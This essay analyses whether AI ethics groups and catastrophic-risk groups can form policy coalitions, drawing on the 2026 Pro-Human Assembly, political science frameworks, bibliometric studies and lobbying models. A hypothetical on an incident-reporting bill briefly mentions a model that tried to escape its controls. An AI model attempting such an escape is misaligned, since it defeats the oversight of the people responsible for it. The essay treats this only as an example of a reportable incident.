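# When coalitions work despite deep disagreement, with lessons for AI risk politics

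## The two camps and what counts as a working coalition

A political coalition is a set of separate organisations that coordinate to change a policy while each keeps its own aims and leadership. Members may agree on little beyond that policy, and some pairings in AI politics are very odd. On 15 September 2026, Bernie Sanders, a left-wing senator from Vermont, and Steve Bannon, a right-wing podcaster and former Trump White House adviser, spoke one after the other at a Washington event called the Pro-Human Assembly. The programme also listed Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just left the AI company Anthropic. According to Reuters' *US Senator Sanders and podcaster Bannon, longtime foes, to urge AI restrictions* (2026), Coxon resigned partly because the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". *Coxon, Bernie and Bannon unite for "pro-human" AI* (Curi, 2026)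 also lists as planned speakers the president of a teachers' union, a Catholic archbishop, a Republican senator, and Megan Garcia, whose son died by suicide after interacting with a chatbot.

Sanders and Bannon both attacked the power of the technology companies, but they wanted nearly opposite policies on China. Sanders asked Trump to negotiate a treaty with Xi Jinping that would pause the development of advanced AI, while Bannon wanted to cut China off from American chips and technology before turning to rules at home (Curi 2026, *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit*). They also differed on who should act. Sanders was about to introduce a bill in Congress to ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, while Bannon thought Congress was too slow and wanted the president to act alone (Stan 2026, *Hit the brakes*).

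The people this alliance most needed were unmoved that week. NPR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon to share a stage* (2026) quoted House Speaker Mike Johnson warning that a moratorium would give China the lead. Johnson thought companies, rather than Congress, should police safety. Trump said the industry's own warnings were exaggerated. But Senator Elizabeth Warren backed a pause on advanced AI the day after the assembly. Sharing a stage can show politicians that worry about AI crosses party lines. Passing a law takes much more, and how much more depends on what the allies have promised each other.

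### Three forms of coalition and four tests

A joint letter requires the least of its signatories, who lend their names but need not spend money or ever speak to one another again. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), the text behind the September event, is a letter of this kind. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, brought together unions, faith groups, conservative media figures and progressive organisations. *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026) describes how they wrote 33 principles over several workshops and ratified them in New Orleans. Since then, 908 individuals and 313 organisations have signed the declaration, including Bannon and Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser.

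Some of its principles are specific, such as criminal penalties for executives responsible for certain systems aimed at children. Others ("AI monopolies... must be avoided") are broad enough to fit many different laws. It doesn't mention China, so neither Sanders's supporters nor Bannon's had to compromise on that issue. The AFL-CIO Tech Institute, an arm of the main federation of American unions, endorsed only the "spirit" of the principles, a reservation that a letter can easily accommodate. In an attached statement, the institute called work central to human dignity and rejected the idea that AI adoption is inevitable.

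Partners in a campaign for one bill have to decide together which changes they can accept, because a bill has definitions, thresholds and penalties, and legislators offer amendments to them at short notice. The partners also have to use lobbyists' time and political favours to support those decisions. The campaign ends when the bill passes or fails.

Campaigns *against* a bill are easier to assemble than campaigns for one, since the partners can reject a text without agreeing on a replacement. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed moratorium on state AI laws. Justen, in *A guide to the AI tribes*, credits the result to a "horseshoe coalition" that had Bannon and the Republican senators Josh Hawley and Rand Paul on the same side as Sanders and Warren. It is doubtful that this was a coalition in the strict sense, because Justen describes people who opposed the same clause,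 which they could have done without coordinating.

A standing alliance lasts beyond any single bill. It has shared staff or money and some way to make decisions, and its members will eventually face questions that nobody had in mind when they joined. The AFL-CIO, where each union keeps its own leadership, is an old and very developed example. It has adopted principles on AI, but Gage notes in *The AI Factions* that the building trades want the construction jobs that data centres bring, the actors' and writers' unions are fighting separately over consent and pay for training data, and the federation has not brought these blocs to a single position.

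"Working" can mean several things for any of these forms, and people who argue about whether a coalition worked are often using different ones. Four tests keep them apart:

1. The coalition forms. Organisations commit something, if only their names, to a common demand.
2. It lasts past the first serious dispute between its members.
3. A government adopts its measure or, where the coalition is fighting a measure, drops it.
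4. The adopted measure still contains what each partner joined for.

A coalition can pass the third test and fail the fourth. Suppose one partner supports a bill for its rules on automated hiring and another for its rules on dangerous models, and the sponsor cuts the hiring rules to win the last few votes. The press would report a victory for the coalition, but the first partner would have used its credibility to help pass a law without the rules it wanted. Garcia had this kind of trade in mind when she told Curi before the assembly that parents would not accept "a bad AI law" in exchange for a good version of the Kids Online Safety Act, a proposed law on social media.

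Passing the third test is also weak evidence that the coalition was needed. Laws pass because of scandals, elections and shifts in opinion, and a coalition that was campaigning at the time will usually claim the credit.

By these standards, the Pro-Human Assembly had passed an easy version of the first test with a letter and a day of speeches. China was the obvious candidate for the second test, but nobody on the stage had to settle the issue that day.

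### Near-term harm groups and catastrophic risk groups

People in AI policy argue most about a narrower alliance than the one on that stage. It would join two kinds of organisation that both want AI regulated but have often distrusted each other.

Near-term harm groups are organisations mainly concerned with harm AI does now, such as discrimination, surveillance, job loss or harm to children. Many people in them call their field AI ethics. Justen traces the field to research on fairness at universities and AI companies in the mid-2010s, particularly findings of racial bias in facial recognition and in tools used for prison sentencing. Its best-known figure is Timnit Gebru, who studied bias at Google until she lost her job there in 2020 in a public dispute. She then founded the Distributed AI Research Institute with grants from foundations including Ford and MacArthur. The AI Now Institute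 is another centre of the field, and researchers meet at an annual conference on fairness, accountability and transparency.

The nearest thing to a common legal programme is probably the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which the Biden White House published in 2022 and which Justen counts as work this field inspired. The non-binding document set out protections against discriminatory algorithms and abusive data practices, a right to know when an automated system is in use, and a right to reach a human instead. Near-term harm groups have generally wanted such protections written into laws that people can enforce, whatever the size of the model.

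Catastrophic risk groups are organisations whose main concern is mass-casualty misuse of AI or loss of human control over it. Many call their field AI safety. Justen begins the field's history with a 1990s mailing list of technological optimists, the Extropians, where a teenage Eliezer Yudkowsky argued for reaching superhuman AI as fast as possible. Within a few years Yudkowsky came to think that nobody knew how to make such a system benevolent, and the online community that formed around his writing took the danger seriously long before most of the industry did. The field's second source was effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most good a donation or a career can do. Many of its leading figures came to rank human extinction among the most pressing problems, and AI among the most likely causes of extinction.

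The main funder came out of effective altruism too. Coefficient Giving, known until recently as Open Philanthropy, gets most of its money from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and has put more than $530 million into reducing risks from advanced AI since 2016. Moskovitz was also an early investor in Anthropic, one of the companies the camp wants regulated, though the stake reportedly went into a separate nonprofit vehicle in 2025. The camp includes the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (co-founded by Yudkowsky), the Center for AI Safety, and the Future of Life Institute, which was therefore not a neutral host of the Pro-Human Assembly.

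They do not all want the same law. Yudkowsky's institute wants to shut down development of the most capable systems. A larger and better-funded wing wants binding rules, such as safety testing or duties to report dangerous incidents, for companies that build frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time). They also disagree about Anthropic. Some consider it hypocritical for building what it warns about, while others see it as a careful company that might set a standard for the rest.

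Justen's guide is useful for dates and names, but its characterisation comes from one side of the quarrel. Justen works for a journalism centre that Coefficient Giving funds, and discloses this. The guide's history of the catastrophic risk side is long and affectionate. Its account of the other side is much shorter and ends by grouping the field under "Bluesky AI", a broad left-leaning opposition named after a social network and marked, Justen writes, by "palpable anti-tech sentiment". Researchers who spent a decade measuring error rates in facial recognition might not recognise themselves in that description.

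That quarrel became public in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling on AI laboratories to pause the training of their most powerful systems for at least six months. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas recall that some of the most deeply felt criticism came from researchers who also worked on AI's risks to society. These critics argued that the letter gave too much attention to speculative dangers and neglected harms the industry was already causing. Two months later, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed it. Their signatures probably reinforced the suspicion, among people who already held it, that talk of extinction suited the companies.

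Bristow and colleagues call the two communities "overlapping", and the overlap has probably grown. Meredith Whittaker, whom Justen lists among the leading figures of AI ethics, endorsed the 2026 declaration alongside Yoshua Bengio, one of the most prominent scientists to warn of catastrophe. The Future of Life Institute now campaigns on job losses and chatbots that harm children. Some people belong to neither camp, such as the Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argue that AI is a "normal" technology like electricity and reject both the utopian and the dystopian picture.

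For a coalition, the difference that matters between the two camps is the kind of harm each exists to prevent. The usual labels, "safety" and "ethics", make the split look neater than it is, because a biased medical system is also a safety problem and human survival is also an ethical one. Timing doesn't separate the camps cleanly either, since Coxon's "end of the decade" comes before many ordinary laws take full effect.

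### The other players of 2026

Two camps were perhaps enough to describe the argument in 2023, but by late 2026 the two together were a minority of those fighting over AI law. Kate Gage, who directs the Higher Ground Institute, sorts the field into six factions in *The AI factions* (2026). The summary below follows that guide and an earlier version of it.

| Faction | How Gage describes it |
|---|---|
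| Tech Right | Venture capitalists such as Marc Andreessen, with money from OpenAI's president. Wants one federal law to override state AI laws. |
| AI Safety | Fears catastrophe from advanced AI. Wants binding rules on frontier companies, with support from both parties. |
| AI Ethics | Takes "safety" to mean freedom from bias and discrimination. Has influence but spends nothing on elections. |
| AI Populists | Tech workers, teachers' unions and Democratic donors. Ask who controls AI and want to make the industry's money toxic. |
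| MAGA Populists | Trump's voters and allies who distrust Big Tech. Worry about children and oppose local data centres. |
| Pragmatists | Shape the text of bills and stay out of campaigns. |

This is one organisation's classification, and others divide the field differently. Schneier, in *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power*, counts three factions, while McQue (2026), in *The AI safety debate is confusing*, describes only a range of competing voices. Justen puts the bias researchers and the wider left in one tribe. Gage separates AI Ethics from AI Populists, arguing that populists care first about who holds power and treat harms such as deepfakes and job loss partly as a way to recruit people to that larger fight. If Gage is right, a catastrophic risk group that reaches an understanding with academic critics of biased algorithms does not automatically have one with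 the teachers' unions. The term "near-term harm groups" covers organisations in both of Gage's factions and, because it includes harm to children, some conservative family organisations.

Industry money is also split. Investors and OpenAI's president pay for the campaign to override state laws, while Anthropic gave $40 million to a nonprofit that wants frontier companies regulated.

Right-wing populists share much of the left's diagnosis. The American Conservative's *How AI Is Splitting the Right* lists their fears as displaced workers, power held by an unaccountable elite, and damage to families and local communities. Their proposals are firmer on chatbots for minors and on data centres than on labour, where the obvious remedies are awkward for Republicans.

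Disagreement over remedies also divides child-safety groups, which otherwise seem well placed to bring the camps together because hardly anyone in politics will speak against protecting children. Gage reports that Fairplay, Encode and Design It For Us want companies to owe minors a legal duty of care and to check users' ages. The Electronic Frontier Foundation and other civil liberties groups object that age checks would put an identity checkpoint on the internet. One of these groups, the Center for Democracy and Technology, signed a letter against such mandates with Americans for Prosperity, a conservative group that usually campaigns for less regulation of business.

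## Working out what the two camps disagree about

When the Center for Democracy and Technology and Americans for Prosperity signed the same letter against age checks, they agreed about one clause and probably about little else. Near-term harm groups and catastrophic risk groups tend to have the opposite problem, because they both want regulation but disagree about what it is for. Some of that disagreement would change which bills an organisation supports, but much of it wouldn't, so it is worth working out which parts would before anyone starts negotiating.

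### Three levels of belief

Political scientists usually analyze such disagreements with the Advocacy Coalition Framework, which Paul Sabatier and Hank Jenkins-Smith developed in the 1980s to explain how rival alliances fight over a policy field for years. Weible and Nohrstedt (2012), in *The advocacy coalition framework*, describe the three levels of belief it rests on. Deep core beliefs are general values and views of human nature, which apply to every subject and hardly ever change. Policy core beliefs are a group's basic position on who is to blame and what government should do in one policy field. Secondary beliefs concern details, such as a threshold, a deadline or the choice of agency.

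Gun control is a good example of the middle level. Teaching material from Maricopa Community Colleges contrasts groups that blame gun violence on easy access to weapons with groups that blame it on mental illness, bad parenting or violent video games. Two people can be equally horrified by a shooting and still take opposite sides because they disagree about what caused it.

Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith expected allies to agree on policy core beliefs and to differ more on secondary ones. They also expected the allies and opponents in a major controversy to stay much the same for a decade or so, and groups to concede details long before they admitted a weakness in their policy core. The agreement on policy core beliefs is true by definition, since they count actors as an advocacy coalition only if those actors share such beliefs and coordinate. The testable part has had mixed results. Weible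 and Nohrstedt cite some studies in which coalitions held together and others in which members defected.

On this account, the two AI camps are unpromising partners. Near-term harm groups mostly blame companies and agencies that use faulty or abusive systems on people who can't fight back, while catastrophic risk groups mostly blame developers who are racing to build systems that nobody knows how to control. They therefore propose different remedies, which means they disagree on policy core beliefs.

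New policy fields may work differently, though. *Analyzing Beliefs and Coordination in Nascent Policy Subsystems* (Ingold, Wiedemann and colleagues, 2025) surveyed the organisations involved in three issues that were new or newly contested in Swiss politics: fracking in the canton of Neuchâtel, food waste, and antibiotic resistance. The survey covered each organisation's most important goals, the policy instruments it supported, and its coordination partners. An organisation's goals were a poor guide to the instruments it supported. In the fracking case, six green groups and left-wing parties differed from the other 16 organisations on goals, but all six belonged to a block of 18 that wanted to restrict or ban fracking. In all three cases, some of the coordination across the dividing lines was denser than coordination inside one of the blocks.

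Political scientists call the resulting alliances "coalitions of convenience". A common opponent, a material interest or agreement on one policy instrument can hold them together for a while, even if their members don't share a view of the problem. The Swiss evidence for them is thin because it covers only 22, 47 and 37 organisations, each surveyed once, and includes no older policy field for comparison.

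Ingold and colleagues treat a field as new when the issue has just arrived, few laws deal with it, and nobody has settled which level of government is responsible. American AI policy meets the last of these conditions in 2026, since Congress and the states are still fighting over who may regulate. If the Swiss pattern carries over, the two camps could work together on particular policy instruments now, but their cooperation would probably get harder to sustain as laws accumulate and positions become fixed.

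### Sorting the disputes

The framework doesn't come with instructions for negotiators, but a procedure follows from it fairly directly.

1. Write down one clause, in words that could appear in a bill.
2. Ask each organisation why it would back or oppose the clause. Sort the reasons into facts, values, causes and strategy.
3. Take each reason in turn and ask the organisation to suppose that the other side is right about it. Would it change its vote, meaning its decision to back, oppose or ignore the clause?
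4. Set aside every dispute that changes nobody's vote, and try to turn each of the others into an edit to the text.

People will not always answer candidly at the third step. *Advocacy Coalition Framework, self-interest and policy change in German munitions policy* (Policy & Politics, 2026) summarises work by Pechmann and Hinkel, who argue that studies of coalitions pay too much attention to beliefs about the public good. They add "material beliefs", which concern short-term benefits to the organisation itself. A group that stands to gain members or money from a clause may give a loftier reason for wanting it.

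Public argument about AI focuses on factual questions, especially how likely a catastrophe is and how soon it could happen. The two camps may disagree less about these questions than it seems. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study, a survey in which experts answer over several rounds and can revise their estimates. In late 2025, its 272 experts judged that, under business as usual, 18 of 24 risks had a better than 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030. The five risks they expected to do the most severe harm included dangerous capabilities and weapons, which worry catastrophic risk groups, and concentrated power and false information, which worry the other camp.

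But "catastrophic" in that study could mean more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, so a market crash could qualify without killing anybody. Rinehart, a critic of AI regulation, makes a related complaint in *The Four Fault Lines in AI Policy* (2024). After about a dozen meetings with people worried about extinction, Rinehart found that they could readily discuss dates and probabilities but were vague about what event they were predicting.

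Negotiators should probably not wait for the two camps to agree on the probability of an AI catastrophe. Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith expected opponents to learn from each other mainly when conflict is moderate and the question has accepted data and theory behind it, and there is no accepted data or theory for estimating this probability.

Disputes about values, which are older and sound deeper, concern how much people not yet born should count and what society owes to those AI is already harming. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) use the phrase "deferred justice" for the ethics side's fear that fairness will have to wait until every speculative danger has been dealt with. Yet on a timeline as short as Coxon's, the people at risk are alive today, and wanting to protect them requires no theory about future generations. The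 value judgement that would swing most votes belongs to neither camp. It is Rinehart's view that society should bear "even large existential risks" if advanced AI reduces mortality, and most members of both camps would presumably oppose a bill built on that principle.

Disagreements about causes do more damage. According to Roytburg and Miller, safety researchers trace failure to a badly specified objective, while ethics researchers trace it to institutions that build old inequalities into new systems. The two diagnoses lead to opposite votes on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A group worried about misuse wants to restrict their release, but one worried about corporate power may want more of them because they reduce everyone's dependence on a few companies. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, find this argument over central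 control throughout both fields' research. Changing a deadline or a fine would not resolve it.

Strategy disputes are mostly about whether political attention is scarce. If a legislature will pass only one AI law this session, helping with someone else's bill means giving up your own. But if passing one law makes the next easier to pass, you give up little by helping.

Some arguments fit none of these categories because they are about the other side's motives. *Why They Disagree* (2025) breaks down speakers' opinions on AI risk into chains of reasoning. In one chain, a speaker attributes the whole discussion of extinction to male anxiety about status. Even if that were true, it would not help a legislator decide whether to support a reporting deadline.

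### One clause worked through

Suppose a catastrophic risk group proposes a bill requiring the developer of a frontier model to report to a state agency, within 15 days, any incident in which the model caused or nearly caused death or serious injury. A near-term harm group is reluctant to support it and gives four reasons. It thinks deaths caused by frontier models are rare compared with cases of people being wrongly refused benefits or jobs. It believes people already being harmed should come first. It expects companies to decide for themselves what counts as an incident. And it thinks this will be the only AI bill to pass this year.

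The disagreement about facts gives neither group a reason to oppose the clause. The near-term harm group doubts that catastrophe is likely, but the reports place no burden on its members, and it would support the clause more strongly if it changed its mind. If the catastrophic risk group became sceptical, it would lose its main reason for supporting the clause, but it would be unlikely to campaign against reporting deaths. The dispute about values is no obstacle either, because the clause takes nothing away from people whom AI is harming now.

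The disagreement about causes matters more. If companies define the incidents and the reports stay secret, a group that sees corporate power as the problem gains very little. The drafters can address this by having the agency define incidents, allowing employees and members of the public to file reports, and requiring published summaries that leave out dangerous technical details. The catastrophic risk group could probably accept all three changes.

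Strategy is harder to write into a clause. The near-term harm group might ask for a wider definition that covers a system that wrongly denies people housing. Its partner may then worry that the agency will get so many reports about screening software that it misses the one about a model that tried to escape its controls, or that a clause on discrimination will lose Republican votes. The partner could instead promise to campaign for a second bill, and the near-term harm group would have to decide whether to believe it. The argument began with human extinction, but it is now about a definition and a promise, which people can negotiate.

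The same steps give a different answer for a ban on superintelligence. An organisation that thinks superintelligence is a marketing story has little reason to use its influence to ban it, while one that expects it within a few years might give up almost anything else to get the ban. The disagreement about facts determines whether each side supports the ban, so the two may do better to leave it out of a joint campaign.

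### How far apart the research fields are

Two recent studies measured the distance between the camps, though only among researchers and their papers. Roytburg and Miller used keyword lists and a language model to pick out 6,442 papers on AI safety or AI ethics from the 102,329 papers at twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025. Only 9.5% of the selected papers used keywords from both fields. Among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of collaborations were within a camp. People in opposite camps were also harder to connect through chains of co-authors. Chains of five steps linked 16.9% of such pairs, compared with 21.5% when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the camp labels at random.

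They conclude that contact between the fields depends on a handful of people, since the best-connected 5% of authors sit on 88.1% of the shortest paths between the camps. This is much weaker evidence than it looks, because the top 5% still sat on 86.4% of the paths when the labels were shuffled. Nearly all of the concentration therefore comes from the shape of the network, in which a few prolific authors connect everyone else. It also matters how one treats people who had used vocabulary from both fields, since they made up 51% of those repeat authors.

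Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh looked instead at how researchers in each field write about the other. They gathered 1,775 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences and 1,780 safety papers from an existing collection and from 35 laboratories and individual researchers. They used a language model to give each paper two scores from 1 to 4, one for how seriously it engages with the other field's positions and one for how far it brings the two fields' concerns together. They then used the scores to sort the papers into four modes of engagement.

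| Mode | What it looks like | Papers | Share of ethics papers | Share of safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Ignores the other field or mentions it in passing | 3,373 | 96.0% | 94.8% |
| Compartmentalized coexistence | Puts both sets of concerns side by side and avoids the tensions | 72 | 1.4% | 2.7% |
| Critical bridging | Works on a shared problem and is open about disagreements | 59 | 1.2% | 2.1% |
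| Radical confrontation | Tries to discredit the other field's framing | 32 | 1.5% | 0.3% |

Disengagement therefore accounts for 95.4% of the papers Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh could score, but the figure is easy to over-read. They describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to engage, while their scoring also counts every paper that had no reason to mention the other field, such as one on making image classifiers robust to noise. The scoring is also rough. The researchers checked 272 papers by hand, and their agreement with the model was at first only moderate or worse (Cohen's kappa was 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration, where 1 is perfect agreement). Kappa rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after they read the model's reasons and revised some of their own scores, which is a generous way to measure agreement.

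Coexistence, one of the four modes, makes for dull research but may be enough for a coalition. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh concede that it lets divergent groups present a united front to regulators without resolving their differences. Supporters of a bill must agree on its text, but they can do so while disagreeing about the reasons for it, which is called an incompletely theorized agreement.

Critics who attack the other camp in print may still share a demand with it. Among the ethics papers, 7 of the 26 in the confrontational group discussed public oversight with real enforcement powers, compared with only 1 of the 21 that tried to build bridges. These numbers are very small, but a campaigner looking for allies on audits or incident reports might do well to call some of the harshest critics.

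None of this measures lobbying. Teachers' unions and parents' groups don't publish at machine learning conferences, and two organisations can back the same amendment without having any authors in common. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh left out funding and lobbying, which they say may be the main causes of confrontation.

### The case against cooperating

Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith's framework includes the "devil shift", the tendency of people in a political fight to exaggerate their opponents' power and malice. This tendency is a good reason to learn each camp's objections from the people who hold them rather than from their opponents.

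The best-known objection from the ethics side is that talk of extinction distracts from real harm. In 2023 the editors of *Nature* wrote that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". *Big bang, low bar* quotes this in order to answer it. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell said in 2024 that the focus on existential threats "takes the focus away from things that are really important right now".

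A second objection is that talk of existential risk legitimises the AI companies. Kayser-Bril, of the German watchdog AlgorithmWatch, makes it in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* (2026). Tobacco companies asked for more evidence of harm, but AI executives, Kayser-Bril argues, advertise enormous future dangers, which "make current risk seem much smaller" and suggest that only AI's makers can control it. The main example is Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, who in September 2023 repeated the industry leaders' warning about extinction and almost immediately praised voluntary rules that companies had designed. Some months later, Kayser-Bril writes, von der Leyen pushed to weaken much of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) goes further and calls the whole existential-risk thesis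 an "ideological distraction" from surveillance and the concentration of computing power.

These objections make an alliance look worse than useless to a near-term harm group, even if everyone warning about extinction is sincere. The group would lend its credibility to a warning that it thinks is crowding out its own work, and in return it might get a law on frontier models that doesn't cover the software landlords use to screen tenants. It would also help establish the people who build the largest models as the natural experts on regulating them.

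The evidence for the mechanism is weaker than the argument for it. Kayser-Bril shows that one event followed another, but von der Leyen could have changed course for many reasons. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) break the distraction argument into four supposed effects of existential risk talk: more hype and investment, more influence for executives who favour self-regulation, corporate messaging about the future, and laws aimed at future systems. For each effect, they ask whether it is real, whether talk of extinction caused it, and whether it would distract anyone.

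Uuk and co-authors find little support for the distraction argument. ChatGPT's release is a simpler explanation for the rise in investment that followed it. California's governor signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk, partly because it ignored smaller models. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, so the paper is not a neutral source. The California example also proves less than it seems to, because the distraction argument is about the hours of lobbying and committee time that went into the bill, and a veto doesn't show how many there were.

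Catastrophic risk groups have their own reasons to avoid an alliance. The essay *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, on LessWrong, a forum where much of that camp argues, mostly defends the idea that worries about AI reinforce each other. But it also complains that ethics concerns are "poisoning the well" for existential ones. According to the essay, the word "safety" had become so tainted in the Trump administration and in Congress that even officials who would listen to an explanation of the extinction risk were hard to reach. This is the polarisation argument, which holds that if lawmakers hear "AI safety" as a left-wing cause, an alliance with the left loses votes that a law on catastrophic risk needs.

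The dilution argument is that adding concerns weakens the demand itself. According to the essay, if advocates present a legislator with five worries, critics will attack the weakest and ignore the rest. A commenter on the essay adds that people who see present harms as the real problem will look for fixes that let development continue, and may "syphon funding/talent away" from work on alignment and on governing advanced systems. A government that has stopped a model from discriminating may feel it has dealt with AI, even though the model may still be one that nobody can control.

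Dilution is a real danger when a bill has room for only a few provisions. The polarisation argument is harder to assess because it rests on one writer's impression of Washington rather than a count of votes. It also applies much more to some partners than to others. Discrimination divides the American parties, while concern about harm to children got Republicans and conservative family organisations involved.

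### What the survey experiments can settle

One part of the distraction argument has been properly tested. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 people, most of them American and 1,500 British. Participants read five news items about AI as an existential threat, its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The items were real headlines that ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the groups would differ in content but not in tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were, and how much they would matter.

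Reading about existential threats made people rate AI as more capable of causing them, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. It didn't reliably reduce their concern about immediate harms. In the first experiment, it made people rate AI as slightly more capable of causing immediate harm too. Across all groups in the third experiment, people rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

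In the second experiment, however, people who had read about existential threats rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After correction for testing many hypotheses, this difference fell just short of the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.051), and the third and largest experiment found no such effect. A few alarming headlines probably do not make people stop caring about bias or job losses.

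However, a respondent can rate every danger a ten, while a senator's office has a fixed number of staff and a foundation has a fixed budget. The distraction argument is mainly about those limits, and opinion data cannot show whether a hearing on extinction displaced one on hiring software, or whether a grant to one camp would otherwise have gone to the other. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a later review, accepts that the experiments count against a simple distraction effect on individuals, but leaves open the effects on funding, expertise, regulators' attention and how institutions set their agendas. Testing those effects would require following grants, hearings and staff time over several years.

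The article also tests only whether fear of extinction reduces concern about present harms. According to the LessWrong comment, evidence that it doesn't is not evidence that concern about present harms leaves fear of extinction intact, and the dilution argument depends on that second question.

Arvind Narayanan, the Princeton researcher who calls AI a "normal" technology, wrote "I was wrong about the distraction argument" in a post that the LessWrong essay quotes. He said he had changed his mind more than a year before the experiments came out. He distinguished the effect on individual opinion from the effect on the coalitions that influence policy, and thought neither had materialised.

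### The case for a broad coalition

The argument for joining forces starts from the fact that a handful of companies decide what to build, how fast to release it and how much outsiders may know. People who fear biased systems and people who fear uncontrollable ones can both want public scrutiny of those decisions, even if they disagree about how capable the systems will become. Secrecy hides both discriminatory and dangerous models, and competition gives companies a reason to cut testing for either problem.

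Each camp also has something the other lacks. Near-term harm groups can point to people AI has already hurt and to years of work on auditing and liability. Catastrophic risk groups bring urgency, technical knowledge of the newest models and a good deal of money. If the two camps spend their time discrediting each other, an industry that would like no rules can quote each against the other. The LessWrong commenter who worried about dilution holds a similar view, and hopes to persuade many kinds of people that halting development would serve their own interests too.

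The two camps can oppose the same companies without supporting the same bill. Limiting corporate power could mean breaking companies up, licensing them or opening their models to everyone. A licence that allows only a few careful companies to build dangerous systems also keeps power with those companies. The case is therefore stronger for measures that expose what companies do, such as audits and incident reports, than for measures that restrict who may build AI systems.

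Even there, a formal coalition is not the only option. Narayanan gives examples, going back to President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, of the two sides helping each other "despite their general unwillingness to work together". Swoboda and colleagues point out that the order dealt with bias, fraud and job losses at a time when warnings of extinction were prominent. If the camps can benefit from each other's work with little direct cooperation, an alliance has to win enough beyond what separate campaigns would to justify the staff time and concessions.

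## Estimating whether an alliance of unlike groups will pay

An alliance between the two camps can be worth the effort only if legislators treat a joint demand differently from two separate ones. There is a decent theoretical reason why they might. Political scientists have studied lobbying coalitions for about thirty years, and their results support the theory in some settings but not in others.

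### Why a legislator might heed unlike allies

A legislator's office hears from more organisations than it can check, but it usually knows what each of them tends to want. If a consumer group backs almost every proposal to regulate technology companies, its support for one more is weak evidence that the proposal is good. Support from a business association that normally fights such proposals is much stronger evidence, because the association would have rejected most of the bad ones.

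Suppose, for illustration, that 40 of every 100 bills like this one are good, meaning that the legislator would support them after studying them properly. The consumer group endorses 90% of good bills and 60% of bad ones, which comes to 36 of each. Its endorsement raises the probability that the bill is good from 40% to 50%. A like-minded ally with the same information would endorse the same 72 bills, so adding its signature would leave the probability at 50%.

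The business association endorses 60% of good bills and 10% of bad ones. Of the 72 bills the consumer group likes, the association would back about 22 good ones and 4 bad ones. If both groups endorse a bill, the probability that it is good rises to about 0.86.

In general, an endorsement multiplies the odds that a bill is good by the rate at which the group endorses good bills, divided by the rate at which it endorses bad ones. That ratio is 1.5 for the consumer group and 6 for the association. Like-minded allies help if they have done their own research, since each multiplies the odds by another 1.5, but it would take five of them to outweigh the association's endorsement.

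The association's signature alone would have raised the legislator's probability from 0.40 to 0.80, so the consumer group's signature adds only six points. If the legislator learns that the association declined the consumer group's request to sign, the probability falls from 0.50 to about 0.31. The calculation also assumes that the association judged the bill on its merits. If it signed in return for a side payment (a benefit outside the main demand), it might endorse 60% of bad bills as well as 60% of good ones, and its signature would leave the probability at 0.50.

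Legislators may care less about whether a bill is good than about whether it can pass. LegBranch's *How divided government affects lobbyist influence in Congress* sets out the political scientist Geoffrey Lorenz's argument that committee chairs, who decide which bills get attention, have little time and prefer bills that will survive the later stages. A bill backed by many industries and causes has support in many districts, so a chair can use the range of supporters as a sign that it will pass. *Lobbying Influence and Agenda Setting in Congress* (2013) proposes a cruder shortcut, in which staff save effort by judging a coalition's credibility rather than its arguments. An alliance could benefit from either habit even if its bill were mediocre.

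### How a joint endorsement can mislead

The consumer group example assumes that allies don't hide what they know. *Information collusion in lobbying coalitions* (Dodyk 2024) works out what happens if they can hide it.

In Dodyk's model, two groups want different versions of a policy, and a policymaker cares only about whether the version proposed is good. A group can spend resources investigating a version before lobbying for it. It can hide a bad result but can't forge evidence. If the groups lobby separately, each investigates and promotes the version it prefers. If they form a coalition, they have to agree on one version first, and then they share their findings and decide together what to show the policymaker.

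The two groups' best strategy depends on the policymaker's alternative, which may be the status quo or a rival proposal. If the alternative is strong, one favourable finding won't beat it, so both groups have to investigate and get good results. The coalition then pools evidence that neither group could have supplied alone, and the policymaker is better informed.

If the alternative is weak, one favourable finding is enough to persuade the policymaker. The first group investigates, and if its result is bad, the second group investigates too. They show the policymaker whichever result came out well, so the policymaker can't tell whether they hid another report or never paid for one.

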